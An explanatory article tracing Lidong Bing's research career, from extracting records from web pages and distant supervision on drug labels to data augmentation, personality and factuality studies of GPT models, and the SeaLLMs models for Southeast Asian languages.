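# Lidong Bing's career in language technology, from university research to Alibaba DAMO Academy and Shanda

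## Education and early research on extracting facts from web pages

Lidong Bing (邴立东) is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate and produce human language. He earned his degrees in China and Hong Kong, then held postdoctoral posts at the Chinese University of Hong Kong from 2013 and at Carnegie Mellon University around 2015 and 2016. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was next a senior researcher at the AI Lab of the Chinese internet company Tencent from 2016 to 2018. He then joined DAMO Academy, the research organisation of the e-commerce group Alibaba, as an R&D director and head of its multilingual team. By January 2025, he described himself on his homepage as vice president and chief scientist of Shanda Group, an investment company.

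Much of Bing's research deals with a shortage of labelled data, the examples marked by people with the right answer from which NLP systems have usually learned. A labelled dataset might contain several thousand sentences in which someone has underlined every drug name. Marking is slow, and in a field like medicine it takes experts. Bing began in information extraction, which turns text or web pages into structured facts, such as a product and its price or a drug and its side effect. Labels soon run short there because every new kind of fact needs its own. A language model partly avoids the problem by learning to predict words in ordinary text, which nobody has to mark. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained this way on very large amounts of text, so that it can also generate language. LLMs came into Bing's work only in the 2020s, so as a student and postdoc he had to find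 other sources of labels.

### Degrees, and some dates that disagree

Bing received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Northeast Normal University, in Changchun, in 2006 and a master's from Peking University in 2009. His papers from Peking, written with Yan Zhang, are about web search and cover grouping search results, weighting links, and picking out the main content of a page. The last of these topics is the closest to his later research.

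He went on to a doctorate in the engineering faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In his CV he dates it to 2013, but the computer science bibliography dblp lists his thesis, *Information discovery from semi-structured record sets on the web*, under 2012, and the author note to a 2014 book of the same name also dates the PhD to 2012. Both dates may be right, since universities often confer a degree some months after the thesis is submitted, and his postgraduate scholarship ran from 2009 to 2012 while his postdoctoral fellowship began in 2013.

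Bing's CV gives only one year, 2016, for his fellowship in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. But he also lists two Carnegie Mellon students he mentored in 2015 and a talk that year to the department's NELL group, which was building a database of facts by having a program read the web continuously. A paper with his Carnegie Mellon address came out in September 2015. So 2016 is most likely the year he left.

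### Finding the records in a page

The thesis is about web pages with repeated structure. In an invented example, a shop's page lists three kettles, with a menu above them and a strip of adverts below. In the page's code, each kettle takes up two table rows, the first with a name and picture and the second with a price and capacity. A shopper can immediately see three products, but a program gets a tree of nested tags, called the Document Object Model (DOM), in which six similar rows sit side by side with nothing to mark where one kettle ends and the next begins.

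The program therefore has to find the part of the tree that holds products, and then decide where to cut it. Six rows can be cut into consecutive groups in 32 ways, and thirty rows in more than 500 million. The right cut gives pieces that resemble one another. Here, rows 1 and 2, rows 3 and 4, and rows 5 and 6 each yield a name, a picture, a price and a capacity. The program can then easily record facts, such as that the first kettle costs $30 and holds 1.7 litres.

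Bing developed two methods for extracting records from web pages. One searches through possible segmentations using a structure he called a record segmentation tree, with rules for abandoning unpromising branches early. The other, Skoga (short for DOM Structure Knowledge Oriented Global Analysis), analyses the DOM tree of the whole page and is meant to handle different kinds of records and of regions that contain them.

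The last part of the thesis work puts the records to use. *Wikipedia entity expansion and attribute extraction from the web using semi-supervised learning*, a 2013 conference paper by Bing, Lam and Wong, describes a method that starts with a few entries collected automatically from a Wikipedia category and uses the infoboxes (the summary panels beside the articles) as clues for finding more members of the category on the web. If Wikipedia has articles on two of the three kettles in the earlier example, and one infobox lists a capacity of 1.7 litres, the program can look for that figure in the shop's records to learn where capacities appear. It can then extract the third kettle, which Wikipedia lacks, and its capacity. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, which uses a few examples with known answers and many without. Nobody had to label the few examples for this work, because Wikipedia's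 editors had already recorded the answers for another purpose.

### Wai Lam

The Lam of that paper is Wai Lam, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who works on text mining and information retrieval. He very probably supervised Bing's thesis, although neither the thesis record nor the CV includes an adviser's name. On his university page, Lam lists Bing among the alumni below his current students, and he co-wrote all seven papers that Bing lists under his doctoral study.

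Bing stayed on with Lam as a postdoc and worked on a wider range of problems. In *Web Page Segmentation with Structured Prediction* (2014), Bing, Guo and colleagues treated dividing a page into blocks as a labelling problem on a graph of candidate boundaries. Some of the co-authors worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose American arm later helped fund Bing's research at Carnegie Mellon. In 2015 he and Lam also published work on summarising several news articles at once.

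Bing and Lam kept publishing together after Bing had left his first two jobs in industry. Their first joint paper dates from 2010, and dblp's *Lidong Bing* page lists a new one from 2025. Two of Lam's later doctoral students, Xin Li and Weiwen Xu, joined DAMO Academy and became frequent co-authors of Bing's.

### Labels from a database, and why they go wrong

At Carnegie Mellon, Bing moved from shop listings to medical text and began working with William Cohen. They studied distant supervision, which produces training labels automatically by matching text against an existing database of facts. *Distant IE by Bootstrapping Using Lists and Document Structure* (Bing, Ling and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to Craven and Kumlien's 1999 work on biomedical text, and then to Mintz and colleagues, who applied it in 2009 with Freebase, a large public database of facts.

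Stomach bleeding is an adverse effect of the painkiller meloxicam. Given this fact, a program searches a page about meloxicam, finds the sentence "It may increase your risk of stomach bleeding", and saves it as an example of how writers describe adverse effects. A database with thousands of facts yields tens of thousands of examples this way, without anyone having to read the pages.

Matching strings can have different meanings. Even the sentence about stomach bleeding that Bing and Cohen chose as their illustration follows a warning against alcohol, and "it" refers to the alcohol. Ambiguous words are a bigger problem. "Weakness" may mean a symptom or a flaw in a clinical trial. A program that labels every occurrence as a symptom will produce many false training examples, and a system trained on them will repeat the mistake.

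Other groups had dealt with wrong labels by using learning methods that tolerated them better. One approach assumed only that at least one of the sentences mentioning a pair of names expressed the fact in question. Bing and Cohen instead tried to clean up the labels before training.

### Spreading labels through lists

*Improving Distant Supervision for Information Extraction Using Label Propagation Through Lists* (Bing, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2015) was their first attempt. It relies on writers' tendency to list things of the same kind together. For example, the meloxicam page lists "chest pain, weakness, shortness of breath, slurred speech" among the reasons for patients to get help. "Chest pain" is hardly ambiguous. Since it is a symptom, the other items in the list, including "weakness", probably are too.

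To apply this across a whole collection, the program draws a graph. On one side are the phrases, on the other the lists and single mentions in which they occur, and a link joins each phrase to every list or mention that contains it. Phrases that Freebase already classifies serve as seeds. An existing algorithm, MultiRankWalk, then spreads their labels along the links. For each type it solves

v = αr + (1 − α)SD⁻¹v

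One can read this as a random walk over the graph. At each step, the walker jumps back to a seed with probability α and otherwise follows a link. The vector r divides the jumps evenly among the seeds of that type, the matrix SD⁻¹ holds the probabilities of stepping from each node to its neighbours, and v is the long-run share of time the walker spends at each node. The program repeats this for every type and gives each node the type whose walker visits it most.

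In a toy graph, "chest pain" is the only symptom seed, and it is linked to one list, which also contains "weakness". With α at 0.1, the value in the 2016 paper, the symptom walker spends about 31% of its time at "chest pain", 47% at the list and 21% at "weakness". A walker that starts from drug names with no link to this list never reaches "weakness", so the word scores zero as a drug and is classified as a symptom.

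The graph cannot classify new documents, so the program uses the highest-scoring lists and mentions of each type to train a support vector machine. This is an ordinary classifier, which learns from the surrounding words and grammar.

Bing and colleagues ran this on 28,590 documents from DailyMed, an American collection of prescription drug labels, and looked for diseases, symptoms, drugs and ingredients. They hid part of Freebase's entries and measured recall, the share of hidden entries that each system recovered. Averaged over ten runs, recall was 0.405, against 0.349 for plain distant supervision and 0.162 for spreading labels without the classifier. No system could have passed 0.617 on this collection. The averages hide where the gain came from:

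| Type | Lists plus classifier | Plain distant supervision | Spreading alone | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.369 | 0.375 | 0.185 | 0.445 |
| Drug | 0.312 | 0.300 | 0.101 | 0.652 |
| Ingredient | 0.489 | 0.408 | 0.117 | 0.700 |
| Symptom | 0.555 | 0.224 | 0.453 | 0.697 |

The lists made almost no difference for diseases and drugs, but they more than doubled recall for symptoms, whose names are the most ambiguous of the four. This difference fits the designers' explanation of why the method works, and is better evidence for it than the overall average.

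A second experiment varied the number of seeds. With only 2.5% of them, roughly 107 names across all four types, the list method reached a precision (the share of its answers that were right) of 0.520 and a recall of 0.216. Plain distant supervision scored 0.317 and 0.139. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different examples, and the spreading algorithm chose the ones used to test the list method. A manual check of 200 of those examples found 99% correct.

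### Adding the layout of the document

The 2016 paper aimed to extract eight relations, including a drug's side effects and a disease's risk factors. Knowing that "nausea" is a symptom isn't enough to identify these relations, since a drug could either cause it or treat it. The paper also returned to using page layout as evidence, as the thesis had.

Lists mostly connect phrases within one document, so a graph built from lists alone is fragmented. To connect it, Bing and colleagues added two small collections, 2,096 drug pages from WebMD and 1,117 disease pages from the Mayo Clinic. The pages in each collection follow a similar plan. If "vomiting" appears under "Side Effects" on the pages of two drugs, it probably has the same relation to both, so the program links the two occurrences. It also links phrases that share a section or have similar surrounding words. A heading alone could not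 serve as a label, because a section on side effects also mentions doctors and pharmacists.

The target collections were the DailyMed documents and 8,596 Wikipedia articles on diseases. To test the systems, the researchers marked 20 pages by hand, which gave 756 facts. They scored the systems by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. F1 rose from 0.175 with plain distant supervision to 0.209 on diseases, and from 0.037 to 0.090 on drugs.

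The second result is the basis for the paper's claim to have doubled performance on one task, but precision on drugs was only 0.050, meaning that about nineteen in twenty answers counted as wrong. The system's highest-confidence answers were more precise, at about 0.5 for diseases and 0.35 for drugs, and some of the "errors" may have been true facts missing from the annotated pages. Even so, anyone using this output to fill a medical database would have had to check it first.

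When the researchers gave plain distant supervision the extra pages as more training text, F1 did not improve (0.174 and 0.034). This comparison is more persuasive than the headline figure because it shows that the benefit came from the links that the layout made possible rather than from the extra text.

### What he kept

Bing and Cohen extended this idea in *Bootstrapping Distantly Supervised IE using Joint Learning and Small Well-structured Corpora* (2016), which learns types and relations together, since a side effect, for example, must also be a symptom. They were still publishing together in 2018, when they described ways for researchers to write such constraints as rules that replace some of the missing labels.

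Neural networks soon replaced graphs and support vector machines in Bing's work, but he continued to work on problems where labels are scarce. His CV lists low-resource and multilingual problems as a speciality. Low-resource languages have little text or labelled data available for training, so the difficulty he had met in drug leaflets affects nearly every task in them. Distant supervision appears again in the title of a 2023 paper on recognising names in text, and dblp lists a 2025 paper by Bing and colleagues on getting strong performance from LLMs "without Gold Labels", meaning without human-checked answers.

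## Tencent, Alibaba and the Singapore language lab to 2022

Bing moved into industry in 2016 as a senior researcher at Tencent AI Lab in Shenzhen. The lab's language group works on text understanding, text generation, dialogue and machine translation, according to Tencent AI Lab's *Natural Language Processing (NLP) Research*. Most of Bing's papers from these years are about understanding or generating text. He worked with Wai Lam's group in Hong Kong on neural networks that summarize text in new wording.

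He also took up sentiment analysis, working out from a text whether its writer likes or dislikes something. Bing lists himself as corresponding author of a 2017 paper on sentiment towards particular features of a product. He published two more papers on sentiment analysis with Xin Li and Lam in 2018, the year he moved to Alibaba.

### DAMO Academy and Bing's titles there

Alibaba had announced DAMO Academy, short for Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook, in October 2017. Sun (2017) reported in *Alibaba Aims to “Master the Laws” of AI* that it would have a budget of more than $15 billion over three years and seven labs across China, the United States, Russia, Israel and Singapore. Natural language processing was among the planned fields.

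Alibaba's executive chairman, Jack Ma, had resisted calls for a research lab for years. In Alibaba Cloud's *Jack Ma Lays Out Hopes, Vision for Alibaba DAMO Academy* (2017), he explains that the company had not been rich enough when staff first suggested one. He wanted the academy to help Alibaba grow, but also to outlive the company and eventually support itself financially. Jeff Zhang, the chief technology officer and head of DAMO, told Sun that he did not want a separate research institution and hoped for a closer connection with the core business.

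In his CV, Bing lists his post at DAMO as "R&D Director, Head of Multilingual Team", with an office in Singapore. The CV's newest paper dates from April 2023, so he probably still held that title then, unless he added papers without updating the rest. In a later profile, Shanda describes him as leader of the Language Technology Lab.

The lab included more than Bing's team. ECOMNLP's *Invited Talks*, a page from a workshop on language technology in e-commerce, lists Fei Huang as a senior director of the same lab, in charge of machine translation and basic NLP tools. Bing may have been promoted from leading his team to leading the whole lab after spring 2023, or Shanda may have used the lab's name for the Singapore group he already ran. Neither the CV nor the profile gives a date for a promotion.

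Shanda describes the lab's work as NLP "for business and globalization". Bing and his co-authors published research on judging from customer-service conversations whether a customer was satisfied, predicting which reviews shoppers would find helpful, and retrieving product descriptions across languages. They also trained systems to pick out brands, colours and materials in Thai and Vietnamese product titles. The papers' tests on shop data don't show that any shop used the results.

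In 2019, Bing became an associate editor of the journal *Neurocomputing* and began reviewing for *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. He also lists regular service as a reviewer and area chair (someone who oversees the reviews for a group of papers) at the main NLP conferences.

### What a reviewer liked, and why

Suppose one of the kettles in the earlier example has 4,000 reviews and an average of 3.5 stars. Buyers may love how fast it boils and hate the leaking lid, but the average shows neither opinion. Aspect-based sentiment analysis finds each feature a reviewer mentions and the opinion about it, so a shop can add up the opinions for each feature. Shoppers can then learn about the lid without reading all the reviews, and the manufacturer can fix it. *SEOpinion* (2023) gives both uses as reasons for summarising reviews this way.

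Earlier systems could find the features and whether the reviewer liked them, but not the reason. In *Knowing What, How and Why*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2019) set out to extract all three at once. Their example is "Waiters are very friendly and the pasta is simply average". The opinion about the waiters is "friendly", which is positive, and the opinion about the pasta is "average", which Peng and colleagues count as negative. Some readers would call "average" neutral, a label the system also had.

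The system works in two stages. In the first, a neural network labels every word, marking targets with their polarity and separately marking opinion words. The network could give different polarities to words in the same target, such as labelling "fugu" positive and "sashimi" negative in "fugu sashimi", so the designers added a gate that carries part of the information about one word to the next.

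The second stage matches opinions to targets. In Peng and colleagues' example, two targets and two opinions make four possible pairs, of which only two are right. They noticed that an opinion is usually close to its target, so they gave the network the distance between them. Distance can't settle every case, because "friendly" is three places from both "waiters" and "pasta", but the network also uses the rest of the sentence to accept or reject a pair.

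Nobody had built a system for this exact task, so Peng and colleagues compared their own system with ones they adapted from other groups. Theirs did better on several benchmark datasets, though this is a weaker test than a comparison with systems designed for the same task.

Later work often adds a fourth element, the category. In "The pizza is very tasty", an example from *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022), the pizza belongs to the category of food. Categories let a restaurant count remarks about "waiters" and "staff" together as remarks about service. In 2021 Bing, Lam and Wenxuan Zhang published work on extracting all four elements and on transferring sentiment analysis from one language to another. Researchers have since used LLMs for the task, and *Learning to Extract Cross-Domain Aspects and Understanding Sentiments Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports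 92% accuracy on a 2015 benchmark.

### Generating new labelled sentences

A system like Peng's learns from sentences in which someone has labelled every word, and most languages have few of these. One remedy is data augmentation, which makes new training examples from existing ones. This is easy with photographs, because a picture of a cat keeps the same label when it is rotated slightly, but harder with sentences, because changing one word can make the labels wrong.

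Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DAGA*, got round this by generating the words and their labels together. They first write each label into the sentence, just before the word it describes. Two invented product titles would become:

- COLOUR red MATERIAL cotton PRODUCT shirt
- COLOUR blue MATERIAL silk PRODUCT dress

They then train a small language model on these sequences. It learns to predict each item, whether word or label, from the items before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step:

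p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

A simplified model might predict each item from only the one before it. In its training data, "red" and "blue" each follow COLOUR once, so the model picks either with probability ½. A MATERIAL label always comes next, then "cotton" or "silk", then a PRODUCT label and "shirt" or "dress", again with probability ½ for each word. The title "COLOUR blue MATERIAL cotton PRODUCT dress" therefore has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The model can produce eight labelled titles, six of them new. The real model uses all the preceding items and learns from at least a thousand sentences.

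Finally, a program separates the labels from the words and discards obvious failures, such as sentences without labels or identical sentences with conflicting labels. The tagger, the system that labels new text, trains on the remaining sentences along with the original examples.

Ding and colleagues tested this mainly on named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and sorting them by type. They used standard datasets for English, German, Spanish and Dutch, and product titles from Southeast Asian shopping sites for Vietnamese and Thai. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with and without the generated sentences.

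| Language | 1,000 sentences | With DAGA | All sentences | With DAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.06 | 61.15 | 83.04 | 83.74 |
| German | 29.71 | 31.83 | 61.10 | 62.44 |
| Spanish | 58.14 | 61.76 | 79.27 | 80.73 |
| Dutch | 37.04 | 38.87 | 70.89 | 72.71 |
| Vietnamese | 55.98 | 60.01 | 76.14 | 77.39 |
| Thai | 49.88 | 54.02 | 67.71 | 69.86 |

The average gain is about 3.1 points with 1,000 labelled sentences and 1.5 with the full labelled set. Thai and Vietnamese gained most with 1,000 sentences, but they were the only languages tested on product titles, so the kind of text may explain their larger gains as well as the language does.

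Ding and colleagues got part of the gain by deleting 5% of the words at random, which is about the simplest augmentation there is. At 1,000 sentences, DAGA beat the better of two versions of random deletion by an average of 1.93 points, though random deletion won in Dutch. On sentiment analysis of laptop and restaurant reviews, random deletion also beat DAGA at 2,000 sentences, but DAGA was ahead at 4,000 and above.

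The generated text suggests why the method helps. In the English training data, the first name "Sandrine" always came before "Testud", so a tagger could memorise the pair. The language model produced "Sandrine Nixon" and "Sandrine Okuda", and a tagger trained on those has to learn more from the surrounding words.

One experiment used distant supervision, which Bing had studied at Carnegie Mellon. The researchers labelled Wikipedia sentences by matching them against a list of known names, then either trained the tagger on them directly or used them to train DAGA's language model. With 1,000 hand-labelled sentences, training the tagger directly scored slightly higher, at 67.36 against 66.67. With 2,000 or more, DAGA scored higher, by 0.68 points at 2,000 and 1.17 at 4,000. Ding and colleagues attributed this to DAGA's greater tolerance of wrong labels.

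### Replacing only the names

With only 100 or 200 labelled sentences to learn from, DAGA's language model often produces ungrammatical output. In *MELM*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2021) kept the human-written sentences and replaced only the names in them. They took XLM-RoBERTa, a model already trained on ordinary text in many languages, and trained it further to fill in missing names.

The labels stay in the sentence while the model does this, to help it choose words of the right type. If "NBC" is missing from "Clinton aide resigns, NBC says", both "Reuters" and "Pompeo" would fit, but "Pompeo" is a person, so the label would be wrong. With the organisation label in the sentence, the model's suggestions included AFP and the BBC. It still made mistakes, such as suggesting "French" for "Clinton". A tagger trained on the original sentences therefore labels the new ones as well, and the program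 discards any where the two sets of labels disagree.

Zhou and colleagues tested English, German, Spanish and Dutch. These are the average F1 scores:

| Labelled sentences per language | No augmentation | DAGA | MELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.65 | 60.54 | 70.44 |
| 200 | 66.52 | 74.10 | 78.27 |
| 400 | 76.81 | 79.78 | 81.87 |
| 800 | 82.95 | 83.45 | 84.37 |

The gain of almost 32 points in the first row is partly due to a very low starting score. With 100 Dutch sentences, the tagger barely learned and scored 21.63, compared with 66.57 with MELM. By 800 sentences, the average gain falls to 1.4 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed the labels from the sentences, the score at 100 sentences fell to 64.19, so the labels account for about six points.

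None of these four is a low-resource language. The researchers simulated a shortage of labeled data by withholding labels, but XLM-RoBERTa had been trained on plenty of unlabeled text in languages such as German and Spanish. A language with little text of any kind might gain less.

The two papers also used different taggers, which affected the scores more than the augmentation did. The tagger in the MELM experiments was itself a large pretrained model. On English it scored 86.35 with 800 sentences and no augmentation, while the older tagger in the DAGA experiments had reached only 83.04 with the full training set.

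### Students shared with Singapore's universities

Ding, Liu, Zhou and Xu were doctoral students in joint programmes between Alibaba and a Singapore university. They published under both affiliations, and a joint research institute of Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University helped fund DAGA and MELM. Zhang had told Sun that university researchers struggled to get enough data and computing power, so access to Alibaba's resources presumably helped attract students.

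Bing's CV lists six joint students. In 2019, Linlin Liu, Ran Zhou and David Low started at Nanyang, and Liying Cheng and Lu Xu started at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Qingyu Tan started at the National University of Singapore in 2020. The list omits Bosheng Ding, although a footnote in DAGA places him in the Nanyang programme. The list may be out of date, or Ding may have had a different supervisor at Alibaba.

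The academic partners often co-authored the students' papers. Shafiq Joty and Chunyan Miao of Nanyang worked on DAGA, and Miao also worked on MELM. Wei Lu of the University of Technology and Design co-authored the paper on waiters and pasta, and worked with Cheng on matching the points in a referee's report to the author's replies. Tan and Hwee Tou Ng of the National University studied how to extract relations between names when a dataset's annotators have missed some true relations.

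Soujanya Poria, another frequent collaborator, wrote a paper with Bing and Yew Ken Chia on generating training sentences for relations that have no labelled examples. Luo Si, a colleague at DAMO, co-authored that paper and more than a dozen others on Bing's CV from 2020 to 2022.

Cheng and Tan later helped build SeaLLMs, the lab's large language models for Southeast Asian languages. Ding had turned to LLMs by December 2022, when he, Joty, Bing and others released *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, a preprint on whether OpenAI's model could label data itself.

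## Large language models and safety research at the lab, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could sort reviews, pick out names or summarise articles without separate training for each task. Bing's group had spent four years building systems for these tasks, but it quickly changed course. In the publication list on Bing's homepage, most of the 2022 titles are about extracting names and relations, judging reviews or summarising text. Two preprints from December 2022 are about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and by 2024 nearly every title is about large language models.

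In *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Wenxuan Zhang, Yue Deng and colleagues tested LLMs on 13 tasks and 26 datasets to see how much of the older work the new models had made unnecessary. The LLMs were good at deciding whether a whole review was positive. Smaller systems trained for the purpose were better at extracting structured opinions, as in the sentence about waiters and pasta, but they needed plenty of labelled examples. When there were only a handful per task, the LLMs did better. The study used models from early 2023, and later ones are much stronger.

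### Personality tests for GPT-3

In *Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?*, one of the December 2022 preprints, Xingxuan Li and colleagues, including Bing, gave language models questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. They did this because they thought safety checks focused too much on single toxic sentences and too little on a model's answers as a whole.

The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements, nine each for Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with "It's not wise to tell your secrets" raises the Machiavellianism score. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements and covers broader traits, such as agreeableness. Because a model's choice can depend on the order of the options, Li and colleagues repeated the questions with the options rearranged and averaged the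 results.

GPT-3 and two models tuned to follow instructions, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Google's FLAN-T5, all scored above the human average for dark traits on the first questionnaire. The tuned models scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism, although their developers had tried to make them safer. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, found the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questionnaires about well-being, scores rose with each successive GPT model. The researchers also lowered a model's dark-trait scores by training it on favourable answers to the Big Five questionnaire.

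These scores probably do not mean what they would mean for a person. A person can respond to the statement "I have never gotten into trouble with the law", from the psychopathy section, from memory, but a language model has no past to remember, so its answer reflects its training text and how its developers tuned it. The well-being statements about satisfaction with one's life have the same problem.

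The Machiavellianism result could also reflect a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads. Agreement raises the score on all nine Machiavellianism statements, so a model with this tendency will look manipulative. Instruction tuning could plausibly strengthen the tendency.

Psychologists trust such questionnaires because people's answers correlate with their behavior. Showing the same for language models would require evidence that models with high scores manipulate users more often than models with low scores. Without that evidence, the tests measure only how a model describes itself, which may matter to a company building a companion chatbot but is weak evidence of a personality.

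### Mistakes in a search demonstration

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a new version of its search engine Bing, which is unrelated to Lidong Bing. A language model used the search results to write an answer. In one example it summarised the quarterly results of the clothing company Gap and gave an operating margin of 5.9%, although Gap had reported 4.6%.

*Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023), by Ruochen Zhao, Xingxuan Li and colleagues, examined mistakes in public demonstrations by Microsoft and Google. Even when a search engine finds the right document, the model can get a figure wrong because it generates its summary word by word instead of copying from the page. People who ask for a summary to avoid reading the report are the least likely to notice. The study used a few published examples, so it doesn't show how often such errors occurred,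 but the companies had presumably chosen those examples to impress.

Bing lists stories by CNN, CNBC and Fortune as "follow-up reports" on the study, but other people were examining the same Microsoft demonstration at the time, so the coverage may have drawn only partly on the study. Zhao and Li each later led work on having a model check its reasoning against outside sources, published in 2023 and 2024.

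### Exams and videos

The group also tested how well the new models worked outside English. Many multilingual tests were translations of English ones, which did little to test knowledge of a country's own history or literature. For M3Exam (2023), Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues instead collected 12,317 questions from real school exams in nine languages, at three levels of education. About 23% of the questions require looking at a picture. Even GPT-4 struggled with languages that have little training text or use a non-Latin script. In *SeaLLMs* (2023), Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT-3.5 answered 75% of the English exam questions correctly and 37% of the Thai ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between the exams, since Thai and English pupils sit different papers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues later built SeaExam from Southeast Asian school exams and reported in their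 abstract that it separated good models from weak ones better than translated tests did.

Video-LLaMA (2023), by Hang Zhang, Xin Li and Bing, let a language model answer questions about a video's pictures and sound. An existing image model processes frames from the video, and a small trained network condenses the result, including the order of the frames, into a form the language model can process alongside words. A second branch does the same for sound. The researchers kept the large models fixed and trained mainly the connecting parts, using more than two million short captioned videos and about 595,000 captioned images. They had too few captioned sounds, so they trained the sound branch on captioned pictures and relied on ImageBind, a Meta model that represents matching sounds and pictures in similar ways. The paper shows that the design could work through example conversations, but it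 gives no benchmark scores to show how often it did. The model had trouble with long videos and sometimes invented details. VideoLLaMA 2 followed in June 2024.

### What a Burmese sentence costs

SeaLLMs was the lab's best-known response to the language gap. Xuan-Phi Nguyen was its lead author, followed by Wenxuan Zhang, Xin Li and Mahani Aljunied.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common sequences of characters have their own tokens, and in a model built mostly for English these are mainly English words and parts of words. A common English word may be one token, while a Burmese word can break down into the individual bytes a computer uses to store its characters, with several bytes for each character.

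Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect by counting the tokens in texts with the same meaning. In this table, the token count for the English version with ChatGPT's vocabulary is set to 1.

| Language | ChatGPT | Llama 2 | SeaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Indonesian | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| Vietnamese | 4.41 | 3.46 | 1.48 |
| Thai | 9.09 | 5.10 | 1.87 |
| Lao | 13.29 | 13.50 | 2.07 |
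| Khmer | 15.56 | 12.14 | 2.67 |
| Burmese | 17.11 | 9.85 | 1.93 |

If an English article takes 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT, the Burmese version takes about 17,000, so a customer who pays by the token pays 17 times as much. The Burmese version takes 9,850 tokens in Llama 2, the Meta model from which the first SeaLLMs started. Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at once, so more than half the article doesn't fit. With SeaLLM's vocabulary, the Burmese version takes 1,930 tokens. For Thai, the SeaLLMs paper gives lower ratios in its text than in its table, 4.29 with Llama 2's vocabulary and 1.57 with SeaLLM's, but the two agree if the table's figures are divided by Llama 2's English ratio of 1.19.

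The lab extended the vocabulary with word pieces from NLLB, a Meta translation system that covers about 200 languages. A program splits sample text in the new language using the old vocabulary, then joins neighbouring pieces whenever the result is in NLLB's vocabulary. In an invented example, the old vocabulary splits the Thai greeting "sawatdi", written here in Latin letters, into "sa", "wat" and "di". If "sawat" is in NLLB's vocabulary, the program joins the first two pieces, and if "sawatdi" is too, it adds the third. Both new pieces become candidates, and the program finally drops those that are rare in the sample.

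### Teaching the model the languages

The model had not yet been trained on the new tokens, so the lab continued training it to predict words, using web pages, news, Wikipedia and some scholarly text in Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. The lab mixed in good English text to keep the model from losing what it had already learned, and repeated the best material towards the end.

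The lab then taught the model to follow instructions. Most public examples of instructions and answers were in English, and training on them directly could have weakened the model's ability in smaller languages. So the lab mixed many of the English examples with ordinary multilingual text in an intermediate stage, then finished training on a more balanced set. Some of the regional examples came from local websites, and others were translations or text generated by a model. Native speakers checked and corrected the generated answers, which took less time than writing them from scratch.

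In the last stage, the model chose between two of its own answers according to written criteria. It compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the lab discarded pairs for which its choice changed. The lab then trained the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Other groups had used GPT-4 as the judge, but text in Burmese or Khmer takes so many tokens that this would have been very expensive. As in Bing's earlier work, a program supplied labels that people would otherwise have had to write. However, a model with poor Lao also judges Lao answers poorly.

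### SeaLLMs against ChatGPT

The first models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Version 2 started from Mistral-7B, by the French company Mistral, and version 2.5 from Google's Gemma-7B. Gemma already had a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, so the lab did not extend it. These are the percentages of M3Exam questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Thai |
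|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 75.46 | 60.20 | 58.64 | 49.27 | 37.41 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 61.17 | 43.29 | 39.97 | 35.50 | 23.74 |
| SeaLLM-13B-v1 | 62.69 | 44.50 | 46.45 | 39.28 | 36.39 |
| SeaLLM-7B-v2 | 70.91 | 55.43 | 51.15 | 42.25 | 35.52 |
| SeaLLM-7B-v2.5 | 76.87 | 62.54 | 63.11 | 48.64 | 46.86 |

The comparison between Llama 2 and the first 13B SeaLLM is the most informative about the lab's method, because SeaLLM was built on Llama 2. SeaLLM scored 12.7 points higher in Thai, 6.5 in Vietnamese and 1.5 in English. Of the languages compared, Thai and Vietnamese were also the ones that Llama 2's vocabulary split into the most pieces, which is consistent with the argument for extending the vocabulary. But SeaLLM was also trained on new text in both languages, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from each change.

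Version 2.5 beat ChatGPT-3.5 in every language but Indonesian. On a set of school maths problems translated into Thai, it scored 62.0 to ChatGPT-3.5's 35.8. Some of this performance must come from Gemma, the Google model it was built on, but Nguyen and colleagues gave no scores for Gemma alone for comparison.

Their boldest claim was that SeaLLMs beat ChatGPT-3.5 by large margins in Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Much of the evidence comes from Sea-bench, for which the lab's own linguists assembled the questions and GPT-4 graded the answers. GPT-4 may not have been a reliable judge of Burmese. Bing had just co-written *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, a paper led by Chenhui Shen. The translation results are easier to trust because those tests scored the output against reference translations. The 13B model was also clearly ahead of ChatGPT-3.5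 there in Lao and Khmer, and about level with it in Vietnamese and Indonesian.

The models still made things up, and in Burmese and Lao their output sometimes broke down.

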